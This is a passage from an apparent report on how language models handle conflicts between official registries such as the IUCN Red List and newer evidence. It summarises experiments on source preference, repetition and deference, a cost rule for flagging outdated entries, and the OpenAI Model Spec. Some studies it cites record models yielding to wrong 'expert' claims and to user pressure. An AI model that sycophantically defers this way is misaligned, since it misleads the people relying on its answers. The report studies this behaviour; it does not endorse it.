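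The model should then check whether anyone has reviewed the objection. A petition that IUCN has accepted but not yet ruled on shows only that someone has made an eligible complaint. After a ruling, the model can see which points the reviewers conceded. For instance, the macaque ruling supports the category "Endangered", but the committee rejected the 2022 assessment's figure of a 50 per cent decline in Cambodia, so a model should not rely on that figure. Review by the registry's own committee is weaker than review by outsiders, who are less likely to share the registry's assumptions.

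Agreement among independent bodies counts for more, provided they considered the same question. In October 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service rejected a petition to protect the macaque, finding that it lacked credible information about harm to the species as a whole. NABR cites this decision as support. The finding does count against the 2022 evidence, but it concerned one petition under US law and came a year before IUCN's new assessment. The WHO committee, by contrast, considered the same question as the CDC and drew on research from several countries.

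When a registry publishes its reasoning, a model can check a dispute for itself. IUCN's ruling gives enough detail for a reader to recalculate the generation length and notice that the committee misused its 71 per cent figure. If a registry changes an entry without giving reasons, the model has to rely on the registry's reputation and on what others have found. Still, publication alone isn't a good sign, because the CDC also published its reasons and they were bad.

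Independent agreement and reasoning that stands up to checking should count most among these tests, because an institution can review its own work and still be wrong. A model can't apply any of the tests if it has only the category and a headline about a controversy, so it needs to read the objection and the reply. If it can't find them, it should treat the headline as weak evidence against the entry, because famous animals attract objections whether or not the assessors have made a mistake.

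## What models do when an official source conflicts with other evidence

A careful model would check the dates of conflicting claims, trace each claim to its origin and read the reasons behind it. Models fell far short of this in several experiments, in which researchers gave them conflicting claims and varied each claim's named source, presentation or date. The models often favored claims from official-looking sources, but they also responded strongly to things that have little to do with which claim is right, such as how many times a claim appeared.

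### Government, newspapers and individuals

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used invented facts so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things, and made copies that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions, with both versions about equally plausible.

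In each trial a model saw the two versions as tables and had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers ran every conflict without naming any source, and again with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or named person. They measured how much the sources changed the probability that the model gave to A:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

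Suppose a model chooses table A with a probability of 50 per cent when neither table has a source, and 62 per cent when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a preference for the registry of 12 percentage points, and removes the effect of any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour the table in a particular position, and averaged the results over all the pairs.

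All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 put government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

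A builder can't reliably find out which sources a model favours by asking it. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers mostly matched the models' behaviour but significantly contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Most of the models also seldom indicated that they couldn't settle a conflict. When the sources were named and "Can't be answered" was an option, nine of the 13 models assigned it an average probability of less than 13 per cent. Three Qwen2.5 models and the largest Llama assigned it 40 to 56 per cent. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 assigned it only 0.2 per cent. Builders can't assume that a model will mention a disagreement between sources without being told to.

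Ranking a government agency above an anonymous account is reasonable when a model knows nothing else. But neither table in these conflicts is true, so the experiment can't show whether a model follows the government when it should. The example prompts name the sources but give no dates, so a model couldn't tell a 30-year-old record from one made last week. The models were small or old by current standards, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

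### Repeating the weaker source

Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting version from social media, and varied how the social media version appeared. Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the models' ranking of the sources.

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference | Source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
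| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points | Government |

A second user who agrees with the first adds at least some new evidence, but a second copy of the same user's table adds none. The models responded mainly to the number of copies.

With a real registry, repetition would often favour the official source, because many other pages copy its entries. If a search returns five such pages and one new survey, the old category is both attributed to an official source and repeated more often. Schuster and colleagues didn't test that combination, but their results suggest that a model would often choose the old category over the survey's.

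They tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, which means that they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

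D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The part weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The part weighted 0.8 penalises the student if a repeated table changes its answer.

The fine-tuning examples used only newspapers and named people as sources, and the researchers tested the fine-tuned model on government agencies and social media users. When an unsourced table conflicted with a government one, the fine-tuning and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repeating the unsourced table by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government over no source. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 per cent.

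This method makes a model more consistent but doesn't improve its preferences. If the teacher relies too much on official sources, the student will learn to do the same. A builder could also delete exact duplicates before they reach the model, but web pages that copy a registry usually reword it. The researchers don't know whether their training would work on reworded pages.

### A detailed method and a senior title

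In the invented tables, the source's name was the only reason to prefer one version. Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models more information in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Six models read workplace chat threads about the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county. In the threads, a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party gave conflicting figures, and each model then had to give its own best estimate.

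To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers used a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the analyst says that the company keeps 75 per cent of its customers and the others say 45, 48 and 45 (an average of 46), a model that answers 46 scores 0, one that answers 75 scores 1, and one that answers 66 scores 0.69.

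The analyst sometimes gave only a figure, sometimes added a plausible method with valid statistics, and sometimes added the same method with impossible statistics, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent from 2,400 customer accounts. The researchers also varied whether the senior colleague's message contained signs of rank, such as a mention of meeting the other partners.

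| Model | Gain from adding a method and valid statistics | Index with valid statistics | Index with impossible statistics | Effect of signs of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | +0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.53 | 0.72 | 0.64 | +0.010 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.33 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.013 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.002 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | +0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 | −0.004 |
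| GPT-5.4 | +0.41 | 0.58 | 0.48 | +0.002 |

The first three columns of figures are for threads in which the analyst disagreed with everyone else. Every model moved towards the analyst's view when the analyst's message described a method, and impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Jargon from an unsuitable method had little effect, so the models responded to the kind of analysis described but mostly failed to check whether its numbers were possible.

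The signs of rank made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about official status in general, because the researchers changed only a few words in one message and tested a colleague rather than a registry. They did not vary the outside institution's standing.

The disease thread comes closest to an official record. It sets a county epidemiologist's figures against those from other sources, including the state's hospital surveillance. When the epidemiologist gave only a figure, it had 29 to 44 per cent of the four sources' combined influence, depending on the model. When the epidemiologist also gave a method and valid statistics, that share rose to between 62 and 90 per cent. A newer, less official report that describes its methods well could therefore outweigh a category listed in a registry without explanation, whether or not it should.

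The models could often find the faults when they looked for them. All six identified the impossible confidence interval at least 95 per cent of the time when asked to review the analyst's claim by itself. In the customer threads, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible statistics in only 12 to 29 per cent of cases. When they did question them, they still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more.

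Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact checks to make, and concluded that it produced blanket scepticism. But their figures for three of the models are more encouraging. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also gave impossible statistics about half the weight of valid ones. The checklist made these three models trust good evidence somewhat less, and it didn't help the other three.

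### Wrong answers from an "expert"

A claim of expertise can persuade a model even when no method is given. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question with an added sentence attributing a specific wrong answer to a subject expert, most people, another AI or a student. Their main measure is how often a model switched to that wrong answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the added sentence.

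The models switched 41.1 per cent of the time when the sentence named an expert and 12.5 per cent when it named a majority. Gemma 4 31B followed the expert in 66 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 32B each in 37 per cent, and GPT-5.4 in 17 per cent. For all four models, the word "expert" had more effect than a statement that the source was right 90 per cent of the time.

The models also differed in how they used the source's stated reliability. Gemma switched in 1 per cent of cases when the source was described as right 20 per cent of the time, and in 59 per cent when it was described as right 90 per cent of the time. Qwen switched in 26 to 28 per cent of cases regardless of the stated reliability. A warning that an entry has, say, a 40 per cent chance of being outdated might therefore influence one model but not another.

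Switching isn't always a mistake. The models answered only about half the questions correctly without help, so a real expert would probably have been a better guide than their first answer. When the sentence attributed the correct answer to an expert, accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Some of the correct first answers must also have been lucky guesses. Ravikiran and Vohra accept that their results don't show when deference is rational. Builders should worry that the models followed an expert who gave no name, reasons or evidence.

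Models seem much more likely to defer when they can't check an answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), seven or more models faced pressure from users over difficult puzzles. They gave way in 3.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5 per cent of those about puzzles they couldn't. Reasoning for longer let them solve more of the puzzles. A model can't work out the current population of a tortoise species that way, so without access to surveys it may defer much as it does on a puzzle it can't solve.

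### Memory, documents and users

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) covers all three ways a registry entry can reach a model: through the model's memory, a user or a document. The study builds on ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark that tested a model's memory against outside evidence, and extends its measures to separate users' statements from documents' content. The researchers gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. The prompts included a right or wrong statement from a user, a document or both.

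The researchers estimated how much each source affected the odds of a correct answer. Memory accounted for 44 per cent of the total influence on average. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, though the difference was usually small. On average, a user had about 90 per cent of a document's influence.

The 44 per cent probably overstates the role of memory, because the calculation compares correct memories with incorrect ones but compares a correct statement from a user or document with no statement. It therefore leaves out the damage done by incorrect statements from those sources.

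It is easier to see which source won in cases where the model's own answer conflicted with a single outside statement:

- When the model was right and the statement was wrong, the model kept its answer in 31 to 41 per cent of cases on average, depending on the question set and whether a user or a document made the statement.
- When the model was wrong and the statement was right, the model adopted the statement in 78 to 90 per cent of cases.

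Models usually followed the outside statement even when it was wrong, much as in the study of changing facts described earlier. A model that retrieves an old page could therefore use the category on that page instead of a newer one it had learned in training.

When the statements discussed the question in natural language instead of just naming an answer, the difference between users and documents nearly disappeared, with users having 97 to 99 per cent of a document's influence. If official labels work the same way, a page's wording may matter more than whether it comes from IUCN.

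Fine-tuning made models harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Li and colleagues trained two small models on a mixture of right and wrong statements. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-8B, kept its correct answer against a wrong statement 18 per cent of the time, and after training it did so 67 per cent of the time. But the share of its own mistakes that it corrected when given the right answer fell from 92 to 65 per cent. This could be a problem for questions about registries, because their entries change. The answers to questions about arithmetic and common sense hardly ever do, so a model's memory of them doesn't go out of date. A model trained to keep its answers to such questions might also reject the news that IUCN has moved the sei whale to Vulnerable.

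### Old guidance and new guidance

Official medical guidelines change. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models would endorse current advice and reject outdated advice. The researchers took 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes care, wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each, and used these to produce 4,290 patient scenarios.

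GPT-4o endorsed 90 per cent of the current advice but rejected only 40 per cent of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92 per cent of the current advice and rejected 28 per cent of the outdated advice. A model that agreed with everything would endorse all the current advice and reject none of the outdated advice, so these models may have done well on current advice partly because they tend to agree. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected the most outdated advice, at 80 per cent.

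Looking up the current guidelines made the models more likely to endorse current advice, but Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B became worse at rejecting outdated advice. Llama-3-8B's score for internal contradictions rose from 0.45 to 0.70. The best results came from combining retrieval with fine-tuning that taught the models to prefer current advice to outdated advice.

Wu and colleagues wrote the outdated advice themselves, so it may never have been official guidance anywhere. Models may be less likely to reject real superseded guidance, because it appears in years of textbooks and web pages.

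A model can use the wrong date even when it has both versions of a page and their dates. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with the date of its last edit and the date on which someone had supposedly collected the copy. In one example, the older page says a hockey player is with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one says the Boston Bruins. The question is which team he plays for on 16 July 2025, when the newer page is already available.

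The collection dates should not affect the answer, but five open-weight models often gave the old team when the older page's collection date matched the date in the question and the newer page's was one day later. Across 595 pages, their accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower than when the researchers swapped the two collection dates. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77 to 28 per cent. On a smaller set of pages, the losses were similar even when the researchers told the models not to choose by collection date.

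This is the mistake of treating a registry page fetched today as if its assessment were made today. Newer models may be less prone to it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages, and letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering cut its loss from 30 points to 11. The effect was also much smaller when both collection dates were far from the date in the question.

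In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) showed a small Gemma 4 model an older "Official Guideline" and a newer, informal "Team Update" that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of managing a project. How the documents were described had about four times as much effect on the answer as their order when the two competed directly. But the study used only 13 pairs of words, and neither word in a pair was correct. The official document was also always the older one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of official status from that of age.

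### The case that these experiments leave out

| Experiment | Includes an official or expert source | Sets old information against new | Has a known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Pradhan and Goley | Yes | No | No |
| Ravikiran and Vohra | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with invented old advice | Yes |
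| Oh and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fitch | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these experiments tests an official source that is old and wrong against a newer, less official one that is right. The study by Wu and colleagues comes close, but both its outdated and its current advice are official, so a model never has to make that choice.

The experiments seem to conflict on authority, which mattered a great deal in Ravikiran and Vohra's work and hardly at all in Pradhan and Goley's. The most likely explanation is that the models had different amounts of other evidence to use. An expert's bare endorsement faced no competing argument, while the senior colleague's rank competed with three other sources and sometimes a detailed method. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

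The results on majorities are easier to reconcile. Models favored two social media users over a government agency when each user had a separate copy of the table, yet a sentence about what most people chose had much less effect than one about an expert. The sentence about most people states the claim only once, even though it mentions many people. Schuster and colleagues likewise found little effect when they named two users above a single table.

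A question about the gopher tortoise in 2025 would have been a real example of the missing case, because a widely copied official category from 1996 conflicted with a newer one on a charity's page. The results on official labels and repetition suggest that many models would have given the old category, Vulnerable. The chat-thread results suggest that a page describing the new population estimates and methods could have changed that answer, but that a badly flawed analysis might have changed it almost as easily.

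## Choosing whether to defer, flag or depart

Once a model has weighed an entry's age, the newer evidence and any dispute, it has a rough probability that the entry is wrong, but it still has to decide what to tell the user. A 30 per cent chance of error is a good reason to warn someone planning a road, but perhaps not a child writing a quiz, because the consequences of a mistake would be much more serious for the road.

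### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the entry is wrong. Each of the model's three options then has an expected cost:

- Deferring costs a if the entry is wrong and nothing if it is right, so the expected cost is p × a.
- Departing costs b if the entry is right and nothing if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × b.
- Flagging costs c in both cases, because the user always has more to read and a less definite answer.

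Deferring is cheaper than flagging when p × a is less than c, and departing is cheaper than flagging when (1 − p) × b is less than c. Rearranging these gives the rule:

defer if p < c/a

depart if p > 1 − c/b

flag if p is in between

Suppose that a = 10, b = 20 and c = 1. Only the ratios affect the result. The model should defer if p is below 10 per cent, depart if it is above 95 per cent, and otherwise flag. These numbers make a wrong departure twice as bad as a wrong deferral. That seems a fair default, because a user who repeats an outdated official category can at least say where it came from, unlike one who repeats a model's own mistaken category.

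The engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and can leave an unclear one unclassified.

| Case | Chance that the entry is wrong | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear, 2015 entry, judged by age alone | 10–28% | Flag |
| Gopher tortoise in 2025, 1996 entry, judged by age alone | 26–59% | Flag |
| The worked example after two independent surveys | 87% | Flag |
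| Gopher tortoise in 2025, with the unpublished reassessment | Probably over 95% | Depart |

The last figure is high because IUCN's final check hardly ever changed a category in the freshwater fish assessments described earlier. If tortoise assessments are similar, a model that found "Critically Endangered, in press" on the charity's page in 2025 had very good evidence that "Vulnerable" was out of date.

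An entry's age alone can justify flagging it but hardly ever departing from it. If entries go out of date at 2 per cent a year, the chance that an entry is outdated reaches the 10 per cent limit after about five years, but it would take 150 years to reach 95 per cent. To depart from an entry, a model needs evidence about the species itself.

The rule also assumes that if the entry is wrong, the model's alternative is right, but the Red List has nine categories, so both can be wrong. Suppose a model is 97 per cent sure that "Vulnerable" is too mild, but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the species is Endangered and a 27 per cent chance that it is Critically Endangered. It shouldn't tell the user that the species is Endangered, because it would have only a 70 per cent chance of being right. It can still say that the species is probably at least Endangered, which has a 97 per cent chance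 of being right.

### How the limits move

If a flag costs more, the model should use it less often, and both limits move inwards. With a = 10 and b = 20, they are:

| Cost of a flag (c) | Defer below | Depart above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 80% |
| 6.67 | 67% | 67% |

In the last row the limits meet, and at any higher cost flagging is never the best choice. In general this happens when

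c = ab/(a + b)

Beyond that point, the model should either defer or depart, whichever has the lower expected loss. It should depart if p is above b/(a + b), which is 67 per cent here. This situation could arise when a voice assistant has time for only one word, or when a spreadsheet cell accepts only a category.

The stakes matter just as much. For the child's quiz, a might be 2 and b might be 4. With c still at 1, the model should defer up to 50 per cent and depart above 75 per cent. For the road planner, who could lose months if the species turns out to be more threatened than listed, a might be 100 and b might be 200. The model should then defer only up to 1 per cent and depart only above 99.5 per cent. It would therefore give the category from the polar bear's 2015 entry without comment in the quiz, but flag it in the planner's report.

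Nobody can measure a, b and c precisely for a conversation, and a model often doesn't know who is asking. The rule is more useful to developers, who can set rough values for each product. A homework helper and a tool for environmental consultants shouldn't flag at the same rate.

### What a flag costs

Flagging a record as possibly outdated makes the answer longer. One extra sentence matters little in a long answer, but it can double the length of a short one, and a user who asks about 20 species may get 20 warnings. A flag also makes the answer less clear. Someone who asks whether a tortoise is threatened and reads "Vulnerable, though this may be out of date" still has to decide what to believe.

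The greatest harm from flags that are usually irrelevant may be that people stop reading them. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of its safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, but a doctor who dismisses most alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

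Experiments with language models suggest that readers respond to expressions of doubt, though not fully. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right, but they still relied too much on its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

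In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text didn't improve the answers. They judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's own confidence. A long flag could therefore backfire if the extra detail makes the whole answer seem more authoritative. Both experiments tested doubts about a model's own answer, so they are only indirect evidence about doubts over an official record.

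The cost rule can include readers who ignore flags. If a share f of readers take the category and skip the warning, they are no better off than if the model had deferred. The expected cost of a flag becomes

c + f × p × a

With the original costs and half of readers ignoring flags, the model should defer when the probability that the record is wrong is at most 20 per cent, depart when it is above 76 per cent, and flag in between. For the species with two independent surveys, the probability is 87 per cent, so the model should now depart from the record, because a flag would leave half of readers with a category that is probably wrong.

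These effects are a good reason not to set c too low. At c = 1 and a 2 per cent yearly rate, a model would flag nearly every entry more than five years old. At c = 2, it would start flagging entries at about 11 years old, close to the age at which IUCN marks an entry "needs updating".

### Three answers to one question

A user asks, "How threatened is the gopher tortoise?" The right answer depends on the date and on what the model has found.

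In December 2026 the entry is a few months old, so the model can defer:

> It's Critically Endangered on the IUCN Red List, as of July 2026.

In 2025, a model that had found only the old entry should have flagged it:

> The IUCN Red List lists it as Vulnerable, but that assessment dates from 1996, so it leaves out almost 30 years of surveys. IUCN's tortoise specialist group would know of any newer assessment.

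A model that had also found the charity's page in 2025 should have departed from the entry:

> It's probably Critically Endangered. The Turtle Survival Alliance reports that a new assessment puts it in that category, but IUCN hasn't published the assessment yet. The Red List still shows its 1996 category, Vulnerable.

A model should normally include the year, as the first answer does, even when it defers without a warning. The year takes up almost no space, and it will help anyone who finds the answer in a saved document years later.

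The flag in the second answer gives the date of the assessment, a specific reason to doubt it and somewhere to check. From the reason, the user can tell what kind of error to expect. If the doubt were about a split in the species, for example, a user in Arizona would need to know which tortoise the entry covered, and news of recent surveys wouldn't help. The place to check should be one that could have a newer answer. In 2025, the Red List's own page would only have shown the 1996 category again.

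A generic disclaimer such as "Conservation statuses can change, so please consult official sources" applies to every species on the list, so it gives the user no reason to doubt this entry more than any other. It also sends them back to the registry that is out of date. It takes about as long to read as a specific flag and makes readers more likely to skip the next flag.

### Five kinds of conflict

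*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models adjust their answers to the reason their sources disagree. The researchers collected 458 questions and ran most of them through Google Search, which gave about nine results per question. Two annotators sorted each set of results into one of five types, and a third reviewed their decision. The researchers also specified how a model should answer for each type.

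The last two columns of the table show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, answered in the desired way. The researchers combined the figures for outdated information and misinformation.

| Type | Questions | What the model should do | Ordinary prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without expressing doubt | 78% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate | 83% | 95% |
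| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | 36% | 88% |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest information and, optionally, mention the older | 74% | 80% |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source | 74% | 80% |

With an ordinary prompt, the six model set-ups complied in 59 to 68 per cent of cases overall. They mostly had the facts right. Gemini with reasoning, for example, included the correct answer 91 per cent of the time on questions that had one. When it failed, the problem was often how it presented the answer. A model asked how many people had visited the International Space Station might give an old total and a newer one as if the sources disagreed, when the number had gone up.

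When the researchers told the models which type of conflict they faced, compliance rose by 24 points on average. It rose by only 9 points when the models had to identify the type themselves before answering, probably because they often got it wrong. The best model identified the type correctly 65 per cent of the time. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, also graded the answers. It agreed with human judges on 89 per cent of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

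The researchers also read 40 of the answers in which Gemini with reasoning had failed. When sources agreed, or differed only because some were old, the model often hedged or listed several possible answers. When experts really disagreed, it tended to give one side or favour it heavily. Under the cost rule, it was flagging answers that were clear and deferring on ones that were in dispute. If a developer asked for more caution everywhere, the model would stop favouring one side in real disputes but would hedge even more when the answer was clear.

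Most cases in this report fit one of the five types. The green turtle's different statuses under IUCN and US law are complementary information, and the macaque dispute was a conflict between research outcomes. An old entry that a newer survey contradicts is harder to place. The model should prefer the survey if the entry is outdated, but describe a disagreement if assessors could reasonably reject the survey. Preferring the newest source works well for the total number of visitors to a space station, which can only rise, but less well for a seabird whose surveyors visited half of the colonies. The taxonomy can't replace estimating p, because the model needs that estimate to tell which type of conflict it is dealing with.

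### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

Some developers publish instructions on how models should handle sources and doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. One of that version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

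Earlier versions give more detail. Under the February 2025 version, models were to describe significant views that reliable sources support, giving most attention to those with the strongest scientific support. They were also to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, which is close to the idea behind the cost rule. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission, and warned against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" on questions with no valid opposing view.

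According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October update removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older version and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier expectations about sources and doubt probably still apply in substance.

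Under these principles, a model is at fault if it knows the gopher tortoise's entry dates from 1996 and doesn't mention it when the date would matter to the user. A model that attaches a warning to every entry is also at fault. The principles don't resolve the cases in between, because they set no probability at which a doubt is worth mentioning and don't rank an official record against newer research.

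The most reliable source usually also has the best scientific support, so a model can satisfy both standards at once. The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism is an exception. A model that judged reliability by the institution's standing would repeat the page, while one that followed the scientific support would contradict it. Contradicting the page is right in this case, but the same preference for evidence over institutions could lead a model to overrule a sound Red List entry because of one striking survey. The Spec's principles allow either choice, and the model has to judge how strong the evidence is.

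Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example in which a good new survey contradicts a respected registry would be a useful addition.

The Spec also leaves some of the decision to developers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The maker of a Red List lookup tool could therefore tell a model to report only official categories. This is reasonable if the tool makes clear that it reports listings, but misleading if users think they are getting the model's best estimate of a species' risk.

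Even clear instructions don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models complied with the Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80s, though those tests covered far more than how the models handle sources.

### Answering a question and filling in a form

A model's task may require the official entry even when the model doubts it. Suppose that in 2025 a consultant in Florida asked a model to complete an environmental permit application that required the gopher tortoise's IUCN category. The model had found the unpublished reassessment, so in conversation it should have departed from the entry. But the only correct answer on the form was "Vulnerable", the category IUCN listed. Writing "Critically Endangered" would have put a false statement in an official document under the consultant's name.

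The model should still have told the consultant about its doubt, in a message such as this:

> I entered the current listing, Vulnerable, but it dates from 1996. A new assessment that IUCN hasn't published yet rates the species Critically Endangered. You may want to mention this in the comments before you submit the form.

This puts the entry in the form and sends the flag to a person, whereas a single answer in conversation contains both. The flag also adds little work, since the consultant reads it once and the permit office's software never has to process it.

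A model that checks timber imports against the CITES appendices may find a tree species that isn't listed, even though a recent survey reports that logging has halved its numbers. The model has no legal basis for marking the shipment as controlled. It should record that the species isn't listed and tell a customs officer about the survey. It shouldn't hold the shipment on its own initiative or invent a problem with the paperwork to delay it, even if the species does need protection.

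The timing of a warning matters when the action is hard to undo. According to OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Spec, models should weigh finishing a task quickly against concerns about side effects, including irreversible actions and unwelcome surprises. If the permit would allow someone to clear a species' last patch of forest, a warning after submission is nearly useless, so the model should save the form as a draft and report its doubt before anyone files it. If the consultant reads the warning and decides to go ahead with the official category, the model should normally file the form. Mowshowitz describes the current Spec's position similarly, saying the model should warn people about a mistake but leave the decision to them.

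A model that works through a long list can also give a person too many warnings. If an application covers 500 species and 30 per cent of their entries are more than ten years old, a model that reported every old entry separately would send 150 messages. It would do better to send one summary, starting with the species for which a different category would change the application's outcome, and provide the rest on request. The October 2025 Spec similarly recommended reporting side effects with the key points first and a fuller record available on request.

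Some tasks don't require the official entry. If a donor asks a model to divide a grant among the tortoises at greatest risk, the model doesn't have to use the Red List's categories, and the donor presumably cares about the animals themselves. The model should use its best estimate of each species' risk, as it would when answering a question, and tell the donor wherever that estimate differs from the official category.

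## Correcting people, and how corrections entrench errors

Many users state a species' category while asking about something else, and the model has to decide whether to contradict them. This takes more care than answering a question about the category, because the user's statement is evidence. They may have read this week's news, which is newer than the model's training data, or counted the animals themselves, and their count may be newer than the registry's evidence.

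A mistake also does more harm when the model is correcting someone. A person who asks a question and gets an outdated category is no worse off than if they had looked it up in the registry. But if the model tells someone who was right that they are wrong, they lose a true belief and may stop trusting the source they got it from.

### The sei whale and the Arabian oryx

On 3 December 2026 IUCN moved both species to lower-risk categories. Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026), a Swiss magazine's report on the update, and Nitnaware give the same changes and estimates:

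| Species | Old category | New category | Mature animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sei whale | Endangered | Vulnerable | About 45,000, up from 15,000 in the mid-1970s |
| Arabian oryx | Vulnerable | Near Threatened | More than 1,200 in the wild, up from none in the 1970s |

Suppose a teacher asks a model for a quiz about the sei whale and mentions that the species is listed as Vulnerable. The model was trained before December and can't look up the entry, and its training data lists the whale as Endangered. If it corrects the teacher, the correction will be wrong, and the quiz will teach a class the old category.

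A model that knows the Red List criteria could produce a convincing argument for its mistake. The whale population may still be 50 to 70 per cent below its 1956 level, and under the best-known version of criterion A, a fall of 50 per cent is enough for Endangered. But when the causes of a decline are understood, reversible and over, the thresholds rise to 50 per cent for Vulnerable and 70 per cent for Endangered. Commercial whaling mostly ended in the 1970s, so these higher thresholds probably explain the new category.

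Translation can cause the same mistake. Tierwelt gives the whale's new category as "gefährdet", the German name for Vulnerable, but a dictionary may translate the word as "endangered". The German name for Endangered is "stark gefährdet". The article also describes the whale as still "vom Aussterben bedroht", which means threatened with extinction but is also the German name for Critically Endangered. A model that translates word by word could get any of these three categories from the article, even though the article is correct.

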